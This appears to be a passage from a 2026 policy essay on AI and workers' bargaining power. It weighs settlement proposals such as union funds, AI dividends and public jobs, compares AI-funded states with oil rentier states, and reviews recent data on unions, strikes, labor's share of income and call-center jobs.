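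*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with staff before introducing it. Workers would also sit on company boards. A levy would fund a digital wallet for each worker to spend on union membership, training or legal help from accredited organizations, which would reach people who change jobs often or work where no union exists. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) makes the related point that worker and community groups need money and staff to take part where the important decisions are made.

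All of these plans face a difficult timing problem. As the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* acknowledges, union membership is lowest in the sectors most exposed to AI. The law would have to change first, and unions have limited influence over Congress when a tenth of workers are members. Even if a campaign succeeded, unions might by then have less to win, because a strong union adds far less to pay once a firm can use machines to earn money without its workers. Sectoral bargaining stops one company from undercutting another, but it doesn't change what either could earn without its staff.

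Supporters answer that progress does not have to wait for the federal government. Block and Sachs (2026), in *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement*, point to Massachusetts, where 70,000 ride-hailing drivers won a new union in the spring of 2026. Union membership can also grow very fast when a government needs workers' help, as happened during the Second World War. But the Massachusetts drivers may soon compete with self-driving cars.

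Solidarity Insurance offers a better answer than the bargaining proposals because its plan does not depend on employers needing the fund's members. A union fund could still organize voters even if its members were unemployed. The plan's weak point is its reliance on payroll contributions, which would shrink as jobs disappeared. A levy on the output or revenue of AI, modeled on the coal miners' payment per ton, would hold up better.

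### Settlements that people extract

Hall doubts that anyone can write the settlement yet. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026), he argues that the people affected usually have to force a social contract on the powerful. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from the populist senator Huey Long, from the Townsend movement for old-age pensions, and from workers, who held large strikes in 1934, before the main laws of 1935. Hall credits the British welfare state to wartime mobilization, mass unions and a public that refused to return to prewar conditions.

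His second argument is that the response may lack legitimacy because the companies causing the disruption would design it, and they have an interest in keeping their own position. He compares their papers to a "settlement offer from one party to a negotiation that has not yet begun". People might accept the offer and ask for more, or reject it, but they are unlikely to feel bound by it.

Hall also thinks the offers are too small. Parts of the Democratic left already call for rent control, state-run grocery stores and heavy taxes on wealth, even though there has been no great loss of jobs. He expects that a real shock would bring demands to ban AI in some industries, require workers' consent to automation, set taxes perhaps ten times higher than the companies have in mind, and break up or otherwise restructure the largest AI firms.

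Hall predicts that this backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame. He admits that the number is arbitrary. He bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each one-point rise in unemployment, and a two-point shift in the vote would have been enough to reverse the 2024 election. The estimates come mostly from recessions, when output falls along with jobs, and may not hold in what he calls jobless prosperity, when the economy booms as people lose work. He thinks voters shut out of a boom could be angrier than voters in a slump. The anger might also spread well beyond the unemployed, because people judge the economy partly by what happens to neighbors and others like themselves.

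American unemployment was 4.1 percent in the autumn of 2026, according to Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, so Hall's threshold would be about 6 percent. Economists in a survey that Hall cites forecast 6 percent for 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, which would just meet that threshold. Anthropic reserves its stronger measures for unemployment of about 10 percent. If Hall is right, angry voters would be demanding bans while Anthropic's schedule still provided for training grants and investment accounts.

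A rise in unemployment does not reliably produce a settlement, however. The American rate rose from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. Voters replaced the party in the White House and, two years later, the majority in the House of Representatives, but a bill that would have made unions easier to form died in Congress. Hall's threshold may be a fair guide to when a government loses an election, but it is a much weaker guide to whether anyone will be organized enough to negotiate afterward.

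For now, Hall wants the companies to supply information and leave the terms of a settlement to others. They have data on how people use AI at work that governments lack, though neither companies nor governments can yet say precisely how many job losses AI has caused. With better measurement, companies could also sign commitments to share profits or compensate workers, which would take effect automatically if job losses reached an agreed level. Researchers should meanwhile study taxes and profit-sharing schemes, because politicians in a crisis use whatever ideas are available.

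Waiting for anger could mean waiting too long. By Hall's own account, the adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century. If AI weakens strikes and protests, people who organize only after losing their jobs may have little left to bargain with. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* also rejects delay, arguing that uncertainty about the size of the shock doesn't excuse failing to help workers today.

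Automatic commitments are Hall's best reply, because they would bind a company before anyone lost leverage. They also bring him closer to the companies than his criticism suggests, since the trigger and the payment must be written in advance, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already propose thresholds. Hall and the companies differ mainly over who negotiates them. A company that set its own trigger could choose one that rarely fired. The unemployment rate would be a risky trigger whoever chose it, because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the share of people working or seeking work to fall by much more than unemployment would rise. Anthropic therefore suggests watching that share too, along with wages and labor's share of income.

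### Dividends or jobs

Gene Sperling, who directed economic policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, thinks most of these drafts have the wrong goal. Companies and politicians increasingly propose an "AI dividend", paid equally to everyone in cash or shares. Sperling accepts that governments would need to tax and share any concentrated gains from AI, but he wants them to spend the money on full employment. He argues that supporters of equal payments undervalue the dignity and social connection that people get from work, and ignore how much a tight labor market raises wages and strengthens workers. He also thinks the payments would probably crowd out money for creating jobs, and that governments would miss the chance to fill unmet needs in care and education.

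Sperling also draws on the New Deal, but on a different part of it. In 1933, with almost 25 percent of workers unemployed, Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques would cost less than public works. Roosevelt chose the jobs, saying that the government had to preserve the self-respect of the unemployed as well as feed them. Sperling calls this principle a "compact of contribution". He argues that taxpayers would keep supporting the programs if they believed that recipients were doing what they could. He would count care for relatives as a contribution, and he opposes the strict work requirements that push sick people and carers out of benefits.

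Sperling reports that young men who joined one of the programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. But the corps supported men only until the economy needed workers again, and it closed in 1942 as the war created jobs everywhere. Anthropic considers the case where that demand for workers doesn't return. It doubts that retraining and job matching could keep everyone employed if AI can substitute for people across most work, and it warns that measures tying income to a job could then do harm. In an earlier essay in Democracy Journal, Sperling argued that governments should steer AI toward improving jobs and create new ones wherever it eliminates them.

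An offer of decent public work would raise private wages more than a dividend of the same value if the fallback that matters in pay talks is a rival job offer, as the Austrian benefit reforms suggested. Neither side mentions this advantage, which would last only as long as private employers still needed people. Both policies depend on continued government funding.

### Leo XIV and *Rerum Novarum*

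Pope Leo XIV has drawn the comparison with the industrial era most deliberately. He signed his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He presented it in person ten days later (Vatican, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Olah gave his warning about displaced labor on the same visit.

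*Rerum Novarum* (1891) responded to the upheavals of industrialization by defending private property and rejecting socialism, but it also insisted that workers could form associations and that employers owed them a living wage. In the new letter, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", Leo calls for guardrails so that AI reduces inequality and improves working conditions, and for limits on technology companies' control of computing power, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. MaltaToday's *Pope Leo XIV warns of AI’s threats in new 42,300 word encyclical* quotes a passage in which he discusses the prospect of a society that guarantees employment to only a small fraction of its people. On that point his position is closer to Sperling's than to that of the dividend advocates.

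Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* could not compel employers to do anything, and it did not bring about a settlement by itself. Catholic unions and parties in countries such as Belgium, Germany and Italy turned its principles into demands and, after the Second World War, into laws, a process that took more than half a century. The Catholic parties are weaker now. Italy's Christian Democrats, who led nearly every government there for more than three decades after the war, dissolved in 1994.

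## Do citizens keep power when the state does not need their work?

Almost every plan for an AI-era settlement depends on the state. Unions need new laws, a dividend needs taxes, and public jobs need a budget every year. Voters would therefore have to keep control of a government that no longer relied on taxing their wages. Drago and Laine doubt that they could, while their critics point to the political strength of pensioners. No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, so the closest evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by income from a resource such as oil rather than by taxes on their people's work.

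### How oil money can weaken accountability

The theory of the rentier state starts from the history of taxation. Kings in early modern England and France needed money, and the people who paid demanded a say in return. A government that sells oil can avoid this exchange. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separates several effects that earlier studies of the Middle East had often combined. Low or no taxes give people less reason to ask what the government does with its money. Heavy spending on jobs, subsidies and favors dampens discontent. The government can also take over or crowd out the business groups, unions and clubs that might have made demands.

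Ross adds two ways oil could weaken citizens' power without the government buying their goodwill. The government can spend the money on soldiers and police. And because oil takes few workers to produce, a country can grow rich without its people moving into the skilled, specialized jobs that give them bargaining power. The second effect is closest to the worry about AI because it comes from the kind of work people do.

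Some specialists doubt the link between taxes and accountability. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that harsh taxes in the Middle East led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy. Saudi Arabia is a more recent example. It introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but Saudis still do not elect a national parliament.

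### The dispute over the oil evidence

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each one from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and checked whether states with large fuel exports relative to their economies had lower scores five years later. He allowed for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, earlier score and worldwide trends. Oil still lowered the score, by an estimated 1.5 points for a state as reliant on it as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. The theory predicts this difference because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private producers.

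Oil did the most damage to democracy in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. Oil did no visible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States. Ross had weaker evidence for how oil does this damage. States that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and goods were more democratic, but allowing for this shrank the effect of oil by only 17 percent, and allowing for military spending shrank it by 6 percent.

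The most serious weakness is in a footnote, where Ross compared each country only with itself over time and the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. The oil states may have been less democratic for reasons that predate oil.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare each of 53 resource-reliant countries with itself over time. When resource income was higher, democracy tended to be lower in eight countries and higher in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. Across 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no general resource curse.

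Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about most of the period. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person at 2007 prices, and until the late 1960s a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profit rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. After about 1980, the oil states fell behind other countries in becoming democracies. The table shows the chance that a country became a democracy in a given year.

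| Period | Oil income under $100 a person | Over $100 a person | Over $500 a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Over the 22 years of the second period, a yearly chance of 3.7 percent compounds to about 56 percent, and a yearly chance of 0.74 percent to about 15 percent.

Andersen and Ross also criticize Haber and Menaldo for tracking resource states without comparing them with other countries. The resource states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster. Looking only at the resource states can therefore hide the possibility that oil slowed their democratization.

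This reply has weak points too. The estimated effect depends heavily on the year in which oil supposedly began to matter. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if that year is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in scores. Andersen and Ross also admit that the data on nationalization are too poor to prove it was the cause.

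If they are right about the cause, it matters a great deal who collects the income. AI companies now keep most of the income from AI, as oil companies once did with oil. A government that lived on taxing or owning AI companies would look more like an oil state after 1974. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, but it raises the same concern as Drago and Laine about governments that live on AI revenue. To address this, it recommends passing the tax early. An early law could let voters decide who gets the money while the government still depends on them, but it would not stop the government from coming to depend on AI revenue.

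Evidence from countries that are running out of oil is more encouraging. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries whose output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend, and by about 13 where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of national output over ten years, protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive. These changes suggest that people regain some power when the state needs their taxes again. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, but Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely. These countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

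Researchers have recently studied where oil harms democracy as well as whether it does. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that countries were on average 8 percent less democratic after their peak of discoveries than they would otherwise have been, and links the damage to the quality of their institutions. Timor-Leste, one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world, is a stable democracy, helped by having several parties committed to elections, none of which could dominate the others. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that the money has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

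Some scholars suspect that the pattern mostly reflects the history of the Middle East. In Ross's own data, treating the Arabian Peninsula as a special case cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60 percent, though it remained significant. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* studies Brunei, a small sultanate on Borneo, and argues that oil shaped the creation of the state during the colonial period. The same may be true of some Gulf monarchies, in which case they had no earlier democracy for oil to damage. Herb, a political scientist who has studied Kuwait, argues that oil income works through several channels, sometimes in opposite directions, and that careful case studies can trace them better than a global statistical model.

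### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf monarchies

| | Norway | Alaska | Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there democracy before the oil? | Yes: parliamentary government from 1884, votes for women and men by 1913, oil in 1969 | Yes: a US state from 1959, with its giant oil field found in 1968 | No: ruling families governed before the oil and still do |
| Who owns the revenue? | The state, through a fund that answers to parliament | The state, which must save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in a fund | The state, which in practice means the ruling family |
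| Can citizens defend their share? | Yes, through elections, parties and unions | In part: they can vote out legislators, who set the dividend every year | Rarely: they can petition or protest, and Kuwaitis had an elected assembly until 2024 |

Norway had strong parties, unions and a professional civil service before it had oil. It taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts the proceeds into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. At the end of 2025 the fund held more than 20 trillion kroner, about $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a 2001 rule, governments should on average spend no more from the fund than its expected return after inflation, now estimated at 3 percent. Withdrawals from the fund pay for about a quarter of the state budget. Norwegians receive no dividend and still pay high taxes, but they get extensive public services.

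Those taxes make Norway a weaker test than it first appears. Most adults of working age have jobs, and about half of employees belong to a union, so the state still needs their taxes and employers still need their work. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can manage a windfall well, but much weaker evidence about a democracy that has no other income.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, whether they work or not. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 by amending the state constitution. This dividend is the closest existing model for the AI dividends in recent proposals. The fund began with a deposit of $734,000. By 2026 it had grown to $91.9 billion and had sent the state $3.8 billion in a year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent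 Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

Alaskans have voted to protect the dividend but have still lost most of it. In 1999 about 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, like any other spending, even though state law contains a formula for it. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor on a promise of full dividends, but could not get a lasting majority for them in the legislature. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so dividends compete directly with schools and roads for money.

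In 2026 the legislature set the dividend at $1,000, plus $200 toward energy bills, for nearly 600,000 people (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, calculates in *The Friday column* that the formula would have paid roughly $3,900 each, a difference of about $1.8 billion in total. The gap is large by any estimate. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, worth more than $3,000 today. Everyone loses the same amount, so the cut takes a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. The economist Matthew Berman, whom Keithley quotes, has called it "the most regressive tax ever proposed."

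The constitution protects the fund's principal, and no legislature has spent it. But inflation erodes its value unless legislators add to it. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the latest year, but for the second year running none of its earnings went into the principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). Alaska only partly fits the intelligence curse. Residents kept the vote, and the state still spends most of the money on public services. But a payment that depended on ordinary legislation shrank as soon as the budget was short, even though almost every voter received it.

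The ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar once relied partly on money from merchants, who expected a voice in return. In a study cited by Ross, Jill Crystal found that oil made both governments less accountable to the merchants. Today most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government, and they pay no income tax. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies and have almost no political rights. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this response from rulers who can afford regular payments.

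Kuwaitis had more protection than their neighbors because their elected assembly could question ministers and often resisted cuts to subsidies. In May 2024 the emir suspended the assembly for up to four years. Since 2024 the government has also stripped tens of thousands of people of citizenship, on which most benefits depend. Gulf citizens can therefore be well off and still have little security, because the ruler decides both how much to pay and who counts as a citizen.

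None of these places is an established democracy whose citizens' work has stopped mattering. Perhaps the nearest example is Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people that became independent in 1968 with an elected parliament. Phosphate exports made it rich, foreigners did much of the mining, and people paid no income tax. Nauru kept its elections, and its governments changed often, but they squandered most of the trust fund meant to support the island once the phosphate ran out. One tiny country is weak evidence that citizens elsewhere would keep their vote.

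### Retirees as a voting bloc

The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that American retirees owe much of their political power to Social Security, the public pension program. In the 1950s they were no more active in politics than younger adults, and in 1959 more than a third of them were poor. Congress raised benefits by an average of 77 percent in 1950 and kept extending them over the next two decades. Older people became more active in politics as the benefits grew.

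In Campbell's account, the program turned its recipients into its defenders. Pensions let people stop working and made them less poor, so they had more time and found it easier to take part in politics. Retirees also paid attention to Congress because they had a large and visible stake in what it did. Interest groups such as AARP could recruit millions of people with a common interest, and politicians began to court them.

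Her best evidence comes from differences among retirees. Richer Americans usually participate more in politics than poorer ones, but low-income retirees, who depend most on Social Security, are more likely than rich retirees to act on that issue, for example by writing to officials. Retirees also react strongly to threats. When the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts to early-retirement benefits in May 1981, the Senate condemned the plan 96 to 0 within two weeks. Congress did reduce benefits in 1983, but the largest cut, a rise in the full retirement age from 65 to 67, applied only to people who were then 45 or younger.

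Receiving money from the state does not always give people this kind of power. Poor American mothers received monthly payments through Aid to Families with Dependent Children, but they had to prove their poverty to caseworkers, many voters resented them, and they had no organization as strong as AARP. Congress ended their legal right to aid in 1996. Retirees, by contrast, could say they had paid for their pensions out of their wages. People who lost their jobs to AI after years of work could make the same argument for their own support, but people who had never found a job could not.

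### How far oil resembles AI

In some ways, AI is probably a greater danger to citizens' power than oil wealth, because oil states still need foreign buyers, oil workers, soldiers and officials. Iran had a rich government and a large army in 1978, when tens of thousands of oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's oil production. Many soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. A government that ran on AI might not need anyone who could strike or desert.

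The comparison with oil may be too gloomy in other ways. Most oil states were already authoritarian when their governments gained control of the oil money. The leading AI companies outside China are mainly in old, rich democracies, where Ross, and Caselli and Tesei, found little sign of harm from oil. But oil states get their money mostly from foreigners, while a government that taxed AI would get much of its money from companies at home, which would want a say in return. If taxpayers win influence over the governments that depend on them, AI would make governments more accountable to a handful of firms.

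Andersen and colleagues found that citizens gained power when oil fields ran dry. Income from AI has no such natural limit, so people could not count on the state needing their taxes again.

Democracies in which taxes on work shrink would provide better evidence. In the average rich country, about half of all tax revenue comes from individual income taxes and social insurance contributions, most of which come from wages. Suppose that share fell to a fifth in some countries as AI took over jobs. If governments of different parties then protected schools and benefits for people without work, even through a recession, retirees would look like a good guide to the future. If they cut those benefits, restricted protest or weakened elections, the oil states would look like a better guide. Researchers would also need to compare these countries with others that still relied on taxes on wages, to avoid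 repeating the mistake that Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's work.

Loudoun County, Virginia, is already a partial test of this question. It has the world's largest cluster of data centers, which supply more than a third of the county government's general revenue. Its residents still work, mostly for other employers, so the county can show what happens when a government relies less on its residents' taxes, but not what happens when nobody needs their labor.

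## How much leverage workers have in 2026

Workers in Loudoun County, like most workers in rich countries, can still cost an employer money by staying home. The two sides disagree about whether that threat is weakening and whether AI is the cause. Those who think AI breaks the precedent can point to American workers' share of income, which fell in 2026 to its lowest level on record, while those who doubt it can point to an unemployment rate of 4 percent. Timing also bears on whether AI is the cause, since American unions had lost most of their strength before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

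### Union membership and strikes

The table starts in 1983, the first year with comparable membership figures for the United States.

| Measure | 1983 | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees in a union | 20.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% (2025) |
| Private-sector employees in a union | 16.8% | 6.0% | 5.9% (2025) |
| Strikes and lockouts of 1,000 or more workers | 81 | 23 | 30 (2025) |
| Workers involved in them | 909,000 | 120,600 | 306,800 (2025) |
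| Unemployment rate | 9.6% | 3.6% | 4.0% (November 2026) |

Union density halved between 1983 and 2022 and has barely moved since, so AI cannot explain the fall. The 2025 rate also does not fully reflect a recent loss of bargaining power. Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* (2026) notes that in March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to ignore union contracts and bargaining rights for nearly a million employees. Many of them may still tell the survey that they belong to a union, even if their agency no longer bargains with it.

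Unions are weakest in the office industries where AI is advancing fastest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 0.8 percent of workers in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services belong to unions, compared with 17.8 percent in utilities. Paolo Natali's New Republic essay *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that AI eliminates these office jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as workers with common interests. Even if that is so, AI can't be the only obstacle, because these workers rarely organized in the decades when employers badly needed them.

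Strikes are more common than they were in the 2010s but still rare by historical standards. There were 30 large stoppages in 2025, compared with an average of 17.8 a year since 2006 and a peak of 470 in 1952, according to the Bureau's *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026). About three-quarters of the workers involved had jobs in state or local government. They stayed out for about three days on average, compared with nearly eleven for private-sector strikers. In a count by Cornell University and the University of Illinois that includes small stoppages, the total fell by nearly 16 percent in 2025, but stoppages in health care and social assistance rose by 58 percent (Becker's Hospital Review's *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (2026)).

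The workers striking most are nurses, teachers and public employees, whose work AI cannot easily take over and whose employers cannot move away. Most of their disputes are about issues older than AI. Labor Notes' *The First-Ever California State Workers’ Strike* (2026) reports that a union representing about 100,000 California state employees held its first strike on October 21, 2026, a one-day walkout over pay, health insurance and the right to work from home.

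European unions are stronger, at least in the north. About two-thirds of employees in Denmark and Sweden belong to one, against about one in seven in Germany and one in ten in France. Membership fell in most rich countries long before AI, and the average share of employees in unions across the OECD halved from 30 percent in 1985 to about 15 percent. Membership understates the reach of some European unions, because French law extends industry agreements to nearly all employees, members or not. Britain lost about 5 million working days to strikes between mid-2022 and the end of 2023, more than in any similar period since the 1980s, but the strikers were reacting to inflation. Unemployment in the European Union was about 6 percent in 2025, close to its lowest rate since 2000.

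### The record-low labor share

American workers received 52.9 percent of what nonfarm businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The agency later revised the figure to 52.8 percent. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of the whole economy's income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This share is lower partly because it leaves out the earnings of self-employed people, whose work the Bureau counts.

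Most of the decline in labor's share of income predates generative AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9 percent in early 2000. By mid-2026 it had fallen about 11 points, or 0.4 points a year. It fell about a full point in the last of those years, according to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database (*Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026)). Economists disagree about why the decline has sped up.

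Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes workers' record-low share of US income "at least in part" to AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the low share mostly predate AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026). He thinks they come from a decade of automation, a hiring pullback after firms overstaffed in the pandemic, and investment in equipment.

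The Bureau's own figures for the second quarter suggest that inflation was another cause. Rising prices lower the labor share unless pay keeps up. Hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent that quarter, output per hour at 1.4 percent and prices at 7.0 percent. If prices had risen at their 2025 rate of 2.4 percent and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen from 53.7 percent to about 53.6 percent instead of 52.9 percent. A technology that replaced workers on a large scale should speed up productivity growth, but productivity grew more slowly than its long-run average of 2.1 percent. The quarter looks more like an oil shock that pay had not caught up with. Pay still had not caught up by the third quarter, when the share was 1.6 percent lower than a year before.

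A researcher interviewed by Talking Points Memo for *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* points instead to deportations of immigrants, which have slowed labor force growth. This can reduce total wages, but a shortage of workers should also raise pay for those who remain, so deportations explain slow job growth better than they explain low pay.

Comparisons with Europe also suggest that technology was not the main cause of the long decline in labor's share of income. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton (2020) found that the share fell in the United States but stayed roughly stable in most large European economies, once they treated housing and self-employment consistently. European firms could use much the same machines and software. GDN Online, reporting the American figures, lists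 weaker unions and globalization among the causes, though European countries globalized too.

The jobs data for late 2026 are ambiguous. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, but partly because people left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). One economist quoted by Rainey still called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, and unemployment is nowhere near Hall's threshold of a two-point rise. But hourly wages grew by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Workers who are hard to replace would normally do better than that, so either the oil shock is hiding workers' leverage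 or they have less of it than the unemployment rate suggests.

### Call centers and first jobs

Call centers are a good place to look for an effect of AI because chatbots can answer many calls. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that employment in the world's call centers was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

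AI could plausibly have done this. In an experiment with 5,172 customer-support agents, AI assistance raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent (described in Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). At that rate, a company could solve the same number of problems with 13 percent fewer hours of work.

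The Philippine industry association, however, says its contact centers and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, and Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment is still growing fast. Offshoring may explain part of the decline in rich countries, but moving jobs does not by itself reduce the world total, so Revelio's global figure is better evidence for an AI effect than any national one. However, Revelio relies heavily on online career profiles, which may miss many low-paid agents in the countries where the industry is growing.

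The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by the spring of 2026, according to official figures quoted in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Call centers still have to fill more than 750,000 positions a year because so many people quit. A company can therefore shrink its staff without layoffs by leaving some of those positions empty, and a union that has won protection against layoffs would have no breach of contract to fight.

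Young people looking for office work may face the same problem. Using payroll records covering millions of American workers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 13 percent relative to other jobs after late 2022. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. Critics doubt that AI caused all of the decline, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Economists at Anthropic found in March 2026 that unemployment had not systematically risen among the most exposed workers, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

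The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect on pay and hours comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many used chatbots at work, but the study ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 2 percent. Its data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks alone, so it is weak evidence about 2026. Strong unions and high benefits may also have reduced the effect in Denmark.

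Freelancers have neither, and AI has hurt them more clearly. Marciniak cites a study in which freelancers in exposed occupations, even those with excellent records, lost work and earnings after ChatGPT and image generators appeared. He also cites evidence that American firms that invested more in AI hired faster than other firms. Together, the studies suggest an early effect on call centers, freelancers and people seeking a first office job, but they do not yet show a loss of leverage across the workforce.

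### What unions have won

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won the best-known contract limits on AI. Studios may not count AI's output as literary or source material, which keeps them from using it to cut a writer's pay or credit. They must tell writers when material they provide came from AI, and they cannot require writers to use AI. The contract did not ban studios from training AI on scripts, but the guild reserved the right to challenge this. Chatbots could not yet write a usable screenplay, so the studios gave up something they did not yet need. The guild gained by bargaining early, as the dockworkers did in 1960.

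Video-game performers had to fight for longer. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck in July 2024 and approved a contract a year later. Companies now need a performer's consent to make a digital replica. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which lets them stop a studio from finishing a game with their synthetic voices.

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts have the most leverage of these groups because ships have to unload at ports. About 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. The contract they approved in February 2025 raises wages by about 62 percent over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may add partly automated machines only with job protections. Unlike the Pacific dockworkers of 1960, they have so far refused to give up their work rules in exchange for money.

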